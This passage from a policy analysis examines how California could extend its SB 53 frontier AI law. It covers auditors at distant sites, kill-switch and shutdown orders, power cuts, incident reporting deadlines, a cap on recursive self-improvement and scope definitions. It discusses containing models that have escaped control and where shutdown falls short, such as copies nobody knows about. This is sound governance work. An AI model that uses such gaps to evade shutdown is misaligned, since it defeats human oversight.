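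*Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (Johnson, 2026) lists further proposals that would require developers to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority.

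The table assumes that the developer has its headquarters in California.

| Measure | Where it has to operate | Is an order to headquarters enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Verify documents | Wherever the auditor can read records and question staff | Yes |
| Embed auditors | Research offices, and possibly data centers | For the company's own sites, usually; for a rented site, the owner must agree |
| Test models during training | Mostly online, on saved copies of the model | Usually, though the company may dispute California's power over training elsewhere |
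| Demonstrate a shutdown | On every computer running the model, by remote control | Yes, if the company controls all the copies |
| Cut a data center's electricity | At the site or on the local grid | No; the site's owner, the host state, a court or the federal government must act |
| Report more incidents | Wherever staff learn of the incident, with the report sent from headquarters | Yes |
| Cap recursive self-improvement | On the computers doing the research | In practice yes, but the legal objection is strong |

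### Auditors in other people's buildings

Verifying a document is the easiest of these measures to apply at a distance. An auditor in San Francisco can compare a framework with job logs, test results and emails, and can question a technician in Texas by video. A promise about locked doors or server cages is harder to check remotely, so the auditor may need to visit the site.

The order's phrase "onsite in their labs" does not specify whether a data center is part of a lab. An auditor in the San Francisco office of OpenAI or Anthropic would see most of the important decisions, but one in Google's California offices could miss research in London. California could order Google to admit auditors to offices it controls, including in London, but British employment and privacy law would still apply there. A private auditor would at least cause less diplomatic trouble than a California official.

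The state would also have to find enough auditors. Under Governor Newsom's order, his administration has until 1 May 2027 to publish the application requirements for independent verification organizations, the private bodies that would do the audits. Johnson reports that the panel suggested that the state assign auditors to developers, because auditors who depend on developers for work feel pressure to stay on good terms with them. State assignment would also make it harder for a developer to choose an auditor that never visits its distant sites.

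### Where a kill switch would be

Engineers at a developer's headquarters can normally shut down its own models by canceling their jobs, blocking their access to other systems and revoking their passwords. California could require a company to practice this and let an auditor watch, without needing any action from officials in Texas.

A forced shutdown is harder. Johnson says the state's power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. California could ask a judge to order the managers in San Francisco to act, and the judge could hold them in contempt if they refused. That might take days, and the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. The Legislature could save time by specifying in advance who can issue an order, which managers must be reachable at night and how quickly a judge must review the order.

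Cutting the electricity is not a dependable substitute. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither state nor federal officials could lawfully cut a model's power quickly, and that the realistic route to a shutdown is through the courts. California would be in a worse position than the state where the computers are located, because it has no authority over a utility in Tennessee. Texas can make large data centers use less electricity from the grid, but it created that authority for electricity emergencies, and its own officials decide when to use it. California would need an agreement with Texas, or a federal law, to include a power cut in its plan.

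If a developer rents computers, its contract could also require the data center's owner to stop the developer's jobs when the developer or a court asks. This would help if the developer's own controls failed, but it would not stop copies on computers that neither company knew about. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot shut down every copy, so a law requiring developers to prove they can would in effect ban the release of open weights.

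### Incidents that start elsewhere

Wider incident reporting needs less outside help, because the developer only has to send a report. The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. New York gives developers 72 hours to report, compared with California's 15 days. But the New York State Senate's text copies SB 53's requirement that a loss of control cause death or bodily injury, so the Hugging Face attack would probably have gone unreported there too.

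A 48-hour deadline would make it much more important whether the clock starts when a technician in Memphis notices a breach or when the developer hears about it. New York starts the clock once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder for the developer to delay reporting by calling for more investigation. California could adopt that wording and treat what affiliates and data center owners know as known to the developer. Because a developer can't report an incident it hasn't heard about, California would then also have to require developers to make those companies pass on warnings promptly.

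The technician might also report the breach directly. Extending SB 53's whistleblower protection to contractors would help only if the Legislature made clear that the protection covers people who work outside California. A Tennessee employer could challenge such a rule.

In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states share confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. A state that hosts a data center could then learn about a danger there without writing its own reporting law.

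### Limits on how AI develops AI

The proposed cap on recursive self-improvement would regulate distant computers most directly, because it would forbid a company to run certain work in Texas that Texas allows. The company could compare that to California's attempt to control how a firm treated medical waste in Kentucky, and it would have a much better case than it has against SB 53's reporting duties. By contrast, a company could disclose from San Francisco how much computing it devotes to automated research, and it probably already has the figures because it pays for the machines.

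California could reply that the decision to start such research happens at headquarters, but this is true only if the managers stay there. A company might not move to avoid a quarterly summary, but it might move to keep a research method that its competitors could still use. A federal limit would be harder to avoid because it would apply in every state.

### What to change in SB 53's definitions

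The Department of Technology must send the Legislature its first recommendations on SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) describes the department as having to update the law, but only a new statute can close a gap in the definitions.

A scope clause for SB 53 might read:

*This chapter applies to a frontier model if a person in California does a substantial part of the work of designing it or starting, directing or supervising its training; decides how the developer uses it internally; or uses it after the developer makes it available to the public.*

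This wording would cover the San Francisco company's internal model in Texas, because the company's managers and engineers work in California. It would also cover a Grok model that SpaceXAI's engineers trained from Palo Alto. It would leave out a London research model with no California staff or users, unless the Legislature also put a duty on the parent. The word "substantial" would protect a developer with one remote engineer in Oakland, but companies could dispute what it means. The clause would identify which models the law covers, but each duty would still need its own rule on where the company must perform it.

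The department could also recommend a rule for companies that modify someone else's model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat such a company as a provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Suppose one company trains a model with 0.9 × 10^26 operations and a sister company adds 0.5 × 10^26. Under a similar rule, the sister company would count as a developer because it used 56 percent as much computing as the original. A start-up that fine-tuned a large model with 0.005 percent of the original computing would not.

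### The case against broader clauses

A developer could challenge each of these changes in court. SB 53 doesn't mention location, so a court can avoid a constitutional problem by reading the Act narrowly. If the Legislature expressly covered a data center in Tennessee, the court would have to decide whether California has that power, and the state could lose a rule that companies had been following without complaint. Legislators can reduce this risk by putting reporting, security and shutdown duties in separate sections, so that a ruling against one leaves the others in force. They could also apply the reporting duties most broadly, since those are easiest to defend, and require a stronger link to California for rules about how a company trains or secures its models.

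Broader clauses would also make more laws apply to the same event. If a San Francisco company lost control of a model it sold in New York and Europe, and people were injured, it might have to report to three authorities with different deadlines. Under the New York State Senate's text, the state's duties apply in addition to those in other laws. The text lets regulators accept a report made under an equivalent federal rule, but has no similar provision for a report to California. A single failure to report could bring penalties of up to $1 million in each state, and New York's maximum rises to $3 million for later violations.

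The overlap is manageable so far because the laws are so alike. New York adopted the $500 million revenue threshold after Governor Kathy Hochul sought a "unified benchmark" with California, according to the National Law Review. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* advises companies to check whether they can reuse their existing frameworks. Complying with both laws will become harder if California adds embedded auditors and shutdown orders while New York does not, or if both states send auditors to the same office with different instructions. California could accept another state's report or audit when it covers the same facts, and keep its own inspections for matters nobody else has checked.
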